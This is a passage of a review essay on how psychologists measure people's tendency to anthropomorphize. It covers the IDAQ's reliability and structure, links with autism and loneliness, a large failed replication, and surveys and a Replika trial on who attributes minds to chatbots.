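Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) note in *The User-In-Context Framework* that all three factors vary with circumstances as well as between people. Someone may badly need to understand their computer only on the night before a deadline, or be lonely only for the first few months in a new city. So the theory allows for a stable trait but doesn't imply that it matters more than the situation. It also gives little reason to expect a single trait, since one person may have a high IDAQ score because they are lonely, and another because they know little about machines.

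### Consistent answers, a week apart

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning how far people who score high on one question also score high on the others. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, and many researchers consider 0.70 acceptable. Hortensius and colleagues found an alpha of 0.80 for the IDAQ in one sample and 0.78 in another. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports 0.87.

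These figures are less impressive than they look, because alpha also rises with the number of questions. In its standardised form,

α = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*)

where *k* is the number of questions and *r̄* is the average correlation between two of them. With 15 questions, an alpha of 0.78 requires an average correlation of only about 0.19.

Alpha also can't show that the questions measure one tendency. It would still be 0.77 if the questions about animals, nature and machines measured three nearly unrelated tendencies, with questions correlating at 0.45 within a group but only 0.08 between groups.

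Limited evidence suggests that the tendency is stable over time. Participants in Heijnen and colleagues' experiment completed the IDAQ twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. However, participants may have remembered some of their answers, and both times they had just spent about an hour with the same robot. A week is also too short to distinguish a stable trait from the effect of a few months of loneliness.

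Another difficulty is that many people score near the bottom of these scales. When Heijnen and colleagues asked directly about QBo's mind, average totals were between 8 and 9 on a scale from 5 to 35. If most people give the lowest answers, the scale can't distinguish between them, and a few high scorers can strongly affect any correlation.

A trait score should also predict how people respond to specific characters or objects. Hortensius and colleagues showed people *Partly Cloudy*, a short Pixar film about a cloud and a stork, and stopped it 16 times to ask to what extent the characters had feelings, plans and other mental capacities. Among the 241 people in the analysis, these ratings correlated with IDAQ scores at 0.30, or 9 per cent of the variance. This is modest given that the ratings covered the same five capacities as the IDAQ, in plainer words. But the film prompts almost everyone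 to see minds, much as Heider and Simmel's triangles did, so a trait can make less difference.

Questionnaires and other measures can give opposite results about who anthropomorphizes more. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, older adults scored lower than younger adults on the IDAQ but were more sensitive in a task designed to measure anthropomorphism indirectly, through responses to animals' apparent emotions.

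### The ocean and the computer

A person who thinks the ocean is conscious won't necessarily think that a computer has intentions. Someone who believes that all of nature is alive might give the ocean 9 and the computer 0, while someone who often treats machines as if they had intentions might do the reverse. A high rating for the cheetah's emotions may simply reflect what a person has learned about mammals rather than a tendency to anthropomorphize.

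Waytz and colleagues divided the questions into two groups, animals and everything else, so the ocean and the computer fall in the same group. Heijnen and colleagues did not find this division in their data. A model with three groups, technology, animals and nature, fit the answers better and accounted for 56 per cent of the variance, compared with 46 per cent for the best two-group model. However, adding a group always increases this percentage, and their sample of 53 people is too small to settle the question.

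The original analysis is also hard to check. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, lists the IDAQ as meeting 9 of 13 guidelines in its entry *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). Among other things, the 2010 paper did not explain how its authors chose the number of groups or report how strongly each question related to its group.

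If the groups are separate, a total score can be misleading. Marta could have the same total as someone who gives almost no points to animals and many to machines, though the two might respond very differently to a chatbot. Combining different kinds of items can also be a problem for researchers who study only animals. A survey of 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Malaysia and Spain, described in Neuroscience News' *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People*, linked anthropomorphism of animals to religion, education, urban living and social integration. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the survey used the IDAQ, a questionnaire designed for non-human things in general.

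Comparisons between countries also require measurement invariance, which means that equal scores mean the same thing in different groups. Respondents may interpret a question about the ocean's consciousness differently, some as poetic language and others as religious doctrine. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, 82 people answered a five-question version of the IDAQ in English or German. Internal consistency was similar in the two languages, and average scores did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the translation works, but it doesn't establish invariance, because two groups can reach the same average by giving high ratings to different questions.

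The same problem affects comparisons between age groups. Younger adults may have scored higher because they anthropomorphize more, or because they imagine a different machine when they read "the average robot". Children need simpler wording. In *Kids See Human Too*, Severson and Lemm (2016) developed a children's version with questions such as "Does a computer think for itself?" (quoted in the HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF*, 2025). They gave both versions to 304 adults to find out whether the change of wording mattered.

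### Shouting at the printer

The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Neave and colleagues published in 2015, asks about less abstract things than whether a computer has a mind. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "On occasions I feel that my computer/printer is being deliberately awkward". Half of the 20 statements are about adulthood and half are about childhood, including one about tucking a favourite toy into bed. Each answer is scored from 0 to 6, so the total can range from 0 to 120.

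Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, gave the questionnaire to 492 British adults. Internal consistency was high, with an alpha of 0.91, but the statements did not fit well into the intended adult and childhood groups. Scores on the adult half were low, averaging 14 out of 60. The researchers removed the worst-fitting statements, leaving a nine-statement version with a better structure. Its childhood half still depends on people's memories, and its adult half covers very little, with three statements about a computer or printer and one about bad weather.

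The two questionnaires also differ in how clearly they ask about belief. A person can feel that a printer is being awkward without believing that it has intentions. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) argues that anthropomorphism usually works this way, and that people anthropomorphize something when they treat it as a partner in an interaction, whatever they believe about its nature. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Animal Interactions* similarly argues that questionnaires about animals' minds measure a culture's conception of animals, which is only distantly related to how people respond to a real animal.

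The IDAQ's questions are more directly about belief, but people can still read them loosely. In everyday English, people say a shopping trolley has "a mind of its own" when it keeps veering left. Marta's 3 for the computer might mean that she suspects it has a mind to a slight degree, or only that it crashed recently.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, adapted the IDAQ to ask 162 people about AI chatbots, then invited them to explain their ratings. Two participants scored 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, but one wrote that chatbots are "just programs" that do not think, while the other wrote that a chatbot can have a mind of its own, though not beyond what the user requests. A third had a high score, 5.43, but described chatbots as "powerful tools" that need human oversight and didn't mention a mind. These are only a few cases, but they show that people with the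 same score can hold different views and that a high score need not reflect a belief in a chatbot's mind.

### Autistic people and objects

Several studies have found that autistic people anthropomorphize objects more than other people do. White and Remington (2019) gave the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to 350 autistic and non-autistic adults. Clutterbuck and colleagues report that the autistic adults scored higher on the adult statements (*d* = 0.45), but that the groups did not differ significantly on the childhood statements (*d* = 0.09). If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen autistic participant would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic one about 62 per cent of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. *Imagining Others’ Minds* reports that 56 per cent of the autistic participants personified objects.

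Autistic students told Clutterbuck and colleagues that this finding matched their experience, which helped inspire the researchers' study of 492 British adults. The study used a ten-question form to measure autistic traits in the general population, rather than comparing people with and without a diagnosis. People with more autistic traits scored higher on adult anthropomorphism, but after adjustment for age and sex, the traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variance.

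The researchers then found that the original questionnaire lacked measurement invariance, so equal scores might not mean the same thing for people with many and few autistic traits. This casts doubt on their own comparison and on White and Remington's. The nine-statement version passed the test of invariance, and with it autistic traits explained about 1 per cent of the variance in adult anthropomorphism. The difference between people above and below the clinical cut-off for autistic traits was no longer statistically significant, though only 62 people were above it. The relation therefore seems real but small, and it depends on how researchers measure it.

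White and Remington suggested that autistic people may anthropomorphize to cope with loneliness or to make their surroundings less uncertain, which are two of the motives in the three-factor theory. Another possibility is that autistic people are more likely to keep a habit that most children lose. The similar childhood scores fit this idea.

In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, Gao, Si and colleagues (2024) tested both the loneliness and childhood explanations with 685 Chinese adults and 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14. The relation between autistic traits and anthropomorphism differed between the two age groups, so findings about adults may not apply to adolescents.

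Clutterbuck and colleagues offer two further explanations. Autistic people may attribute mental states to both people and objects, even if they sometimes misjudge what another person is thinking. Or they may use interactions with objects as practice for social life. The first explanation distinguishes how often someone attributes mental states from how accurately they do it. Hortensius and colleagues' results support this distinction, as neither IDAQ scores nor ratings of the film characters were related to performance on a test of understanding other people's false beliefs.

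Clutterbuck and colleagues also cite conflicting research, in which autistic people had difficulty attributing humanlike characteristics to moving shapes. The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire asks about toys, printers and the weather, so autistic people's higher scores on it don't show that they attribute more of a mind to chatbots.

### When the trait score already asks about chatbots

Researchers often adapt existing questionnaires to chatbots by asking about the same mental capacities. Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether AI chatbots have a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. The average answer was 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 7. Heijnen and colleagues adapted other questionnaires to a robot called QBo, changing "This person has complex feelings" to "QBo has complex feelings". But they used the answers to measure people's current view of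 the robot, and measured the trait separately with the IDAQ.

Rewording an anthropomorphism scale to ask about chatbots can make an explanation circular. Suppose a study finds that people who score high on anthropomorphism are much more likely to say that ChatGPT is conscious. If the study measured anthropomorphism by asking whether chatbots are conscious, it has found only that people who attribute minds to chatbots attribute one to ChatGPT. The correlation would be high, but it wouldn't explain why some people attribute minds to chatbots and others don't.

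Circularity is less of a problem when the outcome is not itself a view about chatbots' minds. Ashktorab and colleagues studied which kinds of apology people prefer from a chatbot, and views about a chatbot's mind might well affect that preference. But their score measures an attitude to chatbots, which could come from recent conversations with them, rather than a general tendency that people had before they used one.

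The original IDAQ is partly circular too, because a third of its questions are about machines. Suppose that answers about animals, nature and machines vary equally and are uncorrelated with one another, and that only the answers about machines correlate with attributing a mind to a chatbot, at 0.5. The total IDAQ score would then correlate with mind attribution at 0.5/√3, or about 0.29. A researcher might take this as evidence for a general trait, even though there isn't one in this example. The short Anthropomorphism Questionnaire is more prone to this problem, since most of its adult statements are about computers.

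Researchers can avoid this by reporting the three groups of questions separately. If answers about trees and the ocean predict what people later say about a chatbot, that is better evidence for a general tendency than a correlation with answers about computers would be. Researchers should also use the control questions to check for yes-saying.

A general tendency to anthropomorphize may matter less than the situation. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found little or no correlation between participants' IDAQ scores and how they perceived language models or how much they said they relied on them. It suggests that the task, the quality of the answers and the familiarity of the language may have mattered more.

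## Do lonely and anxiously attached people see more mind in objects?

The three-factor theory predicts that lonely people anthropomorphize more than others. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley compares lonely people looking for social contact to hungry people looking for food. Early studies supported the prediction, but a much larger one in 2024 gave it little or no support.

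### Gadgets, gods and greyhounds

*Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported three studies. In one, people answered questions about how lonely they were and rated gadgets for humanlike traits such as free will. Lonelier people gave the gadgets higher ratings. The other two were experiments that made some participants feel lonely. These participants reported stronger belief in supernatural beings such as God and saw pets as more humanlike.

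The experiments matter because the gadget study found only a correlation, which can't show that loneliness was the cause. The researchers also checked whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect, and found that fear did not. Epley told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that there was "something special about loneliness".

However, the gadget study had only 20 people, according to the psychologist John Protzko, whose review appears with Chambers's *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (2022). With a sample that small, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were only 0.1, about 6 in 100 studies of this size would still find a significant positive correlation, and all six would overstate it more than fourfold. If journals mostly publish significant results,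 readers will mostly see these overestimates.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers who repeated published psychology studies, made the first attempt to repeat the experiment on supernatural belief, with 78 people. They found insufficient evidence that people made to feel disconnected believed more strongly in supernatural beings, according to a review published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that assesses research plans.

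### Thinking of someone close

The gadget result held up better. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) gave 178 people online descriptions of four gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings. Another was Pillow Mate, which Gizmodo's *Gadgets are not people* describes as a body-shaped pillow that its owner can program to hug. Participants rated each gadget on social qualities, such as having a mind of its own, and on other qualities, such as efficiency.

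Lonelier participants again saw more humanlike traits in the gadgets. Attachment anxiety predicted the ratings better than loneliness did, while attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep others at a distance, did not predict them. Bartz suggests in *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, from the Association for Psychological Science, that people anthropomorphize because they are searching intensely for support, which anxious people do and avoidant people don't. But anxiety may not be a better predictor than loneliness, since in a sample of 178 a correlation of 0.3 could easily exceed one of 0.2 by chance.

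The study also included an experiment. Before reading about the gadgets, some participants thought about someone important to them whom they trusted, while others thought about an acquaintance. Both groups listed six of the person's traits, imagined being with that person and wrote a few sentences about it. Those who had thought of someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less.

Bartz and colleagues concluded that feeling connected reduces the need to find company in objects. This is plausible, but every participant in the comparison thought about somebody, so thinking about an acquaintance might instead have raised people's ratings by reminding them of what they lacked.

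### A sample of 885

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the gadget study in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the methods before anyone knew the results, so the researchers couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking answer. They aimed for about 1,000 participants, partly because published effects tend to be overestimates, and ended up with 885 people in the United States.

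The replication team measured how chronic loneliness correlated with anthropomorphism of gadgets and of pets, and with belief in supernatural beings. They found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the earlier result. The psychologist Chris Chambers, who oversaw the reviews as editor, called the findings broadly a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024).

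A study of 885 people would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.2, and would detect one of 0.1 about 85 per cent of the time. A strong link between loneliness and these ratings is therefore unlikely. A correlation below 0.1 could easily exist, but it would explain less than 1 per cent of the variance.

Protzko's review of the plan lists several changes from the original study, including a longer loneliness questionnaire, new attention checks, and a random order of questions. The order could matter because in 2008 everybody answered the loneliness questions before rating the gadgets, and having just admitted to being lonely might have affected their ratings. Xiao and colleagues also didn't make anyone feel lonely, so they did not directly test the 2008 experiments on pets and supernatural beings.

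A more serious problem was that ratings bunched at the bottom of the scale (floor responses), as they did for the robot QBo. Protzko asked whether the ratings were lower than in 2008. Xiao and colleagues replied that they couldn't tell, because the 2008 paper did not report average ratings for the gadgets (*Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, Peer Community in Registered Reports). In Bartz and colleagues' study, by contrast, only 13 per cent of participants saw no human characteristics in the gadgets, Kristina Tchalova told Vice (*Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*).

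Xiao and colleagues' measures of anthropomorphism also correlated only weakly with one another. This fits the evidence that the IDAQ's questions about animals, nature and machines may measure separate tendencies. If so, loneliness might affect how people see their dogs but not how they see their alarm clocks, and a combined score would obscure the effect.

Participants who thought the gadgets were easier to control did anthropomorphize them less. The three-factor theory predicts this, since people have less need to explain something that does what they want. But the questions about control and anthropomorphism overlap in meaning, because a gadget completely under its owner's control can hardly have a mind of its own.

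Protzko noticed a similar overlap in another part of the study. Xiao and colleagues found that people who believed more strongly in free will also anthropomorphized supernatural beings more. But one of the questions used to measure anthropomorphism was whether the being had free will, so Protzko asked for an extra analysis without that question.

### Chance, old gadgets and poor measures

The 2008 gadget result had only 20 participants and may have been a false positive, but that would not explain the later positive findings. Bartz and colleagues found the link with nearly nine times as many people, and Gao and colleagues found one among 217 Chinese adults using the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire. In Gao's sample, people one standard deviation lonelier scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on present-day anthropomorphism, after adjusting for autistic traits, number of social ties and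 other factors. However, people with more social ties also scored higher on the questionnaire as a whole, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

A small true correlation would explain much of this mixed record. If it were 0.1, a study of 178 people would detect it about a quarter of the time, so it would be unsurprising if a few studies found it and several did not, especially if null results were less likely to be published.

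The gadgets may have been out of date, since a runaway alarm clock may seem less lifelike to people who are used to talking to their phones. Protzko anticipated this complaint and called it a trap. When researchers find no effect, critics can say that times have changed if the materials are old, or that the study is no longer a replication if the materials were updated. Xiao and colleagues accept that either complaint can be legitimate, but they object to critics who raise it only after seeing the results. They suggest comparing many replications to see whether updating the materials matters.

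The same dispute arose over a study of laptops. In *Data Replicada #5*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) twice repeated an experiment in which describing laptops as people had changed which one consumers chose. The original effect was *d* = 0.45, and the replications, each with more than 500 people, found 0.09 and 0.10. The original researchers replied that materials about technology may need updating. But participants in the replications still rated the laptops described as people as much more humanlike than the others, so that part of the materials still worked.

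The age of the gadgets also can't explain why loneliness was at best weakly related to how people saw their pets, because pets have not become dated since 2008.

Poor measurement is a better explanation, though it too has limits. Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, the loneliness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the gadget ratings have a reliability of only 0.5. The observed correlation would still be about 0.19, which a study of 885 people would hardly miss. Random error alone is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong link. Floor responses can do more damage, and so can a scale that measures something other than anthropomorphism. The link with controllability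 suggests that the gadget ratings were not just noise, but it doesn't establish that they measured what they should. Xiao and colleagues considered the need to validate measures before using them the most important lesson of their study.

### Lonely people who have stopped looking

Loneliness may also be the wrong trait to measure. Someone who has been lonely for ten years may expect rejection and avoid company, while someone with many friends may want more company. If people see minds in objects because they want contact, loneliness will predict this tendency only among those who are still seeking contact.

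*Germ-Free Robotic Friends* (2022) offers some support for this idea. In spring 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 138 people, nearly all native German speakers, recalled a time they were socially excluded, a pleasant time with someone close, or what they had done the day before. They then looked at a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and imagined talking to it.

Recalling exclusion made people feel much more excluded, as intended, but it did not make them attribute more agency or experience to the robot, unlike in an earlier study by Eyssel and Reich. Recalling a pleasant time with someone close also made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with Bartz and colleagues' result. But with fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

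People who had become lonelier since the start of the pandemic attributed more agency to the robot (*r* = 0.22), but not more experience. People who said they were already lonely before the pandemic saw the robot as less warm (*r* = −0.20). This fits the idea that recent loneliness leads people to seek contact while long-lasting loneliness discourages them from seeking it. But the researchers examined dozens of correlations, and a few of this size would probably appear by chance.

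Other robot studies also conflict. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites one study in which loneliness increased the tendency to anthropomorphize social robots and another in which loneliness decreased it. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* reports three studies by Jianning Dang and Li Liu in which making people feel connected led them to anthropomorphize robots more, apparently because they became more interested in contact with them. People made to feel disconnected did not differ from the comparison group. Participants only imagined the robots from pictures, descriptions or a short video.

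Dang and Liu's result contradicts the claim that people see minds in things to make up for missing company, but it is compatible with the claim that they do so because they want contact. Bartz and colleagues' finding on attachment anxiety is also compatible with the second claim. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge, and two dimensions* cites later work by Kwok and colleagues in support of that finding. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 21-day trial of the Replika chatbot in which a desire to connect predicted anthropomorphism but loneliness again did not.

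Wanting contact is therefore the most promising version of the social-need hypothesis, but researchers turned to it partly because the results for loneliness were mixed. They have not yet tested attachment anxiety with a study like the one that failed to support the loneliness hypothesis. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, still describes studies as having supported the prediction that people who lack social connection anthropomorphize more, which overstates the evidence for chronic loneliness.

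### A test that could settle it

A better study would measure loneliness, attachment anxiety and the desire for contact some weeks before participants rated any objects, so that the questions about loneliness couldn't influence the ratings. It would then divide participants at random into four groups, who would rate either the 2008 gadgets or current ones, using either the old questions or a validated measure without floor responses. The explanations predict different results:

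| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The 2008 link was a false positive | Loneliness does not predict ratings in any group |
| The gadgets were out of date | Loneliness predicts ratings of current gadgets but not of the 2008 ones |
| The measures were poor | Loneliness predicts scores on the validated measure, whichever gadgets people rate |
| Wanting contact matters, not loneliness | The desire for contact predicts ratings, and loneliness adds little once researchers adjust for it |

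The link reported in 2008 could be a false positive even if wanting contact does affect how much mind people see in objects. A study would need about 1,050 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

Those correlations still wouldn't show that wanting contact causes people to see minds in objects. To test that, researchers could repeat Bartz and colleagues' experiment with a third group who think about something unrelated to other people, such as a journey to work, and measure everyone's desire for contact just before they rate the gadgets. If thinking of someone close reduces anthropomorphism, people who do so should give lower ratings than people who think about their journey.

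## Who attributes a mind to chatbots?

Surveys differ on how many people think chatbots are conscious, in large part because researchers ask the question and count the answers differently. An early survey, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants answered on a scale from 1 (absolute confidence that ChatGPT was not conscious) to 100 (absolute confidence that it was). A third attributed no conscious experience to it, and the other 67 per cent allowed at least the possibility that it had some.

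The 67 per cent therefore includes people who were almost certain that ChatGPT was not conscious. Marta, who told her sister that of course her chatbot wasn't conscious, might still choose 3 out of 100 and be counted in the 67 per cent. The full headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* adds "Most people say yes", which the survey did not find. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* likewise cites the survey as evidence that conversational AI elicits "high attributions of consciousness".

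*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 AI researchers. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view from which to see, hear or feel things such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI systems already had it. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers.

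These figures are compatible with the 67 per cent in the ChatGPT survey, though they seem to show far more scepticism. If the median is 5 per cent, at least half of the public answered 5 per cent or more. If we counted everyone who allowed some possibility, as the ChatGPT survey did, at least half of the public and at least half of the AI researchers would count as attributing consciousness to AI.

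| Survey | What people rated | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | Consciousness of ChatGPT | 1 to 100 | 67 per cent allowed some possibility |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | Probability that AI systems have subjective experience | 0 to 100 per cent | Median 5, mean 16 |
| Banks and Li | Capacity of AI in general for experience | 1 to 7 | Mean 2.31 |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Seven mental capacities of AI chatbots | 1 to 7 | Mean 2.39 |

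The average answers are closer to each other than the headline figures are. On a 0 to 100 scale, the seven-point means of 2.31 and 2.39 become 22 and 23, not far from Dreksler's mean of 16. The match may be partly luck, because Dreksler's survey measured probability and the seven-point scales measured agreement. But all three averages are near the bottom of their scales. Dreksler's mean is well above the median because a minority gave high probabilities.

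*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the public as increasingly ready to see current technology as conscious, though people still attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. The surveys in the table can't show whether attributions are growing, because they asked different questions. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable samples the same question in different years. Chatbots have also improved greatly since 2024, so these rates may be out of date.

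### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, examined who attributes more of a mind to chatbots. They recruited 183 people aged 18 to 72 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 in the Replika group and 77 in the games group.

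On day 1, before learning which task they would do, participants answered 20 questions about loneliness and rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21, they answered 22 questions about whether Replika, or the word games, could feel, plan and be conscious, and how humanlike it seemed.

Lonelier people did not anthropomorphize Replika more (ρ = 0.03, where ρ is a version of *r* based on people's rank order instead of their exact scores). People who wanted contact more on day 1 anthropomorphized it more (ρ = 0.40), and this link held in each of the three later surveys. With 78 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 for wanting contact, and from about −0.2 to 0.25 for loneliness. A weak link with loneliness is therefore possible, but a strong one is unlikely, as in the registered report on gadgets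 and pets.

How much people wanted contact hardly predicted how they saw the word games (ρ = 0.07). This makes yes-saying a less likely explanation, since someone who tends to give high ratings should give them to Wordle too. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much people wanted contact, so the link is only a correlation and could come from something else, such as a general enthusiasm that raises people's answers to both sets of questions.

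It is also unclear whether this finding reflects a trait. The questions were about what people wanted at that moment, and someone might have wanted company on day 1 because of an argument that morning. The answers did predict ratings three weeks later, which suggests that they reflected something more lasting, but a passing mood might also have shaped an early impression of Replika that persisted.

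On average, Replika did not affect loneliness, social health or how participants rated the effect of their daily task on their social lives. The Replika group wanted contact more than the word-games group on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of the people assigned to word games.

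Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more also said it had a greater effect on their social interactions and relationships (ρ = 0.52), usually for the better. However, they did not score significantly higher or lower on a separate 18-question scale of social health. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that wanting contact leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which then increases its social effect. In their model, a one-point increase in the wish for contact goes with a 0.54-point increase in anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism goes with a 0.30-point increase in social effect. The product, 0.16, is a little over half of the total association between the wish for contact and social effect (0.29). But participants rated Replika's humanlikeness and its social effect in the same surveys, so people who enjoyed the conversations may have rated both higher.

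Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether psychologically vulnerable people reported greater social effects. On day 1, they measured current mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They then clustered Replika users with similar scores into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said Replika had affected them (*p* = 0.40).

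This is evidence against a large difference, but not against a moderate one. With groups of 31 and 47, a difference must be about two-thirds of a standard deviation for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The outcome measure also did not distinguish harm from help. Participants rated the effect from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers used the distance from the neutral point, 4. Someone who felt that Replika had badly damaged their friendships would score 3, as would someone who felt that it had greatly improved them. If the vulnerable users had mostly been harmed and the others mostly helped, the researchers could have found no difference.

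### Twenty predictors for 78 people

Guingrich and Graziano then explored which of 29 characteristics, all measured on day 1, best predicted how much people anthropomorphized Replika. A stepwise regression kept 20 of the characteristics and explained 75 per cent of the variance. A second method, LASSO, kept six and explained about 35 per cent.

The gap illustrates overfitting, which happens when a model fits accidents of one sample that won't recur in the next. Suppose two of the 78 people are left-handed and both happen to find Replika very humanlike. A model that includes handedness will fit these 78 people better but will probably predict the next 78 worse.

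The stepwise method chose predictors using AIC, a score that combines a model's fit with a penalty for each predictor. This method keeps a useless predictor about 16 per cent of the time, so it would have kept four or five of the 29 characteristics even if all of them had been useless. The 75 per cent figure is adjusted for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for the search that selected them. The model also had only about four people for each predictor.

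Some of the model's results look like chance findings. It predicted that lesbian participants would anthropomorphize Replika 1.13 points less on a seven-point scale, but only seven of the people recruited across both groups, about 4 per cent, identified as gay or lesbian, so this estimate rests on a few people at most. The model also predicted more anthropomorphism from people who believed that AI has agency but less from people who believed that it has experience, even though the measure of anthropomorphism included questions about both.

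LASSO makes overfitting less likely by choosing the coefficients that minimise

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

A larger λ makes the method shrink the coefficients more, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the participants into ten groups, fits the model to nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until it has tested the model on every group. Predictors that work only by chance tend to fail on the people left out. Even 35 per cent may be somewhat optimistic, since all ten groups came from the same small sample.

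Of the six predictors that LASSO kept, five were views about AI that people already held on day 1:

- belief that AI has agency
- belief that AI is conscious
- a positive personal attitude to AI
- positive expectations of what AI will do for society
- negative expectations, which predicted less anthropomorphism

The sixth predictor was the wish for contact. Guingrich and Graziano emphasise that both models retained it, but its coefficient fell from 0.42 in the stepwise model to 0.03 in LASSO. Other things being equal, LASSO predicts that someone whose wish for contact is one point higher on a five-point scale will anthropomorphize Replika only 0.03 points more. LASSO shrinks coefficients by design, so this is an underestimate, but it suggests that wanting contact adds little to a prediction based on people's attitudes to AI.

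The attitudes help predict who will attribute a mind to a chatbot but don't explain much, because they partly overlap with the belief they are meant to explain. Trait questionnaires that ask about chatbots have the same problem. Someone who believes that AI is conscious will probably say a week later that Replika is conscious.

### Use, knowledge and personality

In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users of tools like ChatGPT were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. Talking to a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who already see it as conscious may talk to it more.

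Technical knowledge seems to have the opposite relation. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Martina Mara and others, which found that people who knew more about AI anthropomorphized a language model less. Knowledge predicted anthropomorphism better than personality did, among both experts and lay people. This doesn't contradict the finding about frequent users, since someone can talk to a chatbot every evening without knowing how it works.

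Some people who know a lot about AI still think it may have a mind, however. The AI researchers in Dreksler's study put the probability that AI already has subjective experience at 12 per cent on average, compared with the public's 16 per cent. This difference is small relative to the variation within each group (*d* of about 0.16). The researchers also gave a lower average probability than the public that AI would never have subjective experience (29 per cent compared with 37 per cent). The best-known person to have called a language model sentient was a Google engineer, who did so in 2022.

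Evidence on trait anthropomorphism is limited. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dunigan Folk and others in which people's general tendency to anthropomorphize predicted how socially connected they felt after talking to a chatbot. But feeling connected to a chatbot is not the same as attributing a mind to it.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes an experiment with conversational agents designed to differ in how artificial and how Machiavellian, or manipulative, they seemed. Participants' trait anthropomorphism accounted for about 15 per cent of the variance in ratings of Machiavellianism that the other factors left unexplained, while the agents' design accounted for less than 1 per cent and had no detectable effect. For ratings of artificiality, design accounted for 19 per cent and trait anthropomorphism for about 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.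 Most participants scored low on trait anthropomorphism, so the results may not apply well to people who score high.

*Personality Meets the Machine* (Huang and Lan, 2025) found that the personality traits openness and neuroticism were related to how intimate Chinese users felt with their AI companions, but intimacy is again a different outcome from mind attribution. In the Replika trial, LASSO kept neither trait as a predictor. Fabes and colleagues cite *Personality, identity, and Artificial Intelligence* (Matthews and Bliuc, 2026) for the claim that both traits affect how people respond to chatbots, but that article is a five-page editorial on topics for research, not a new study.

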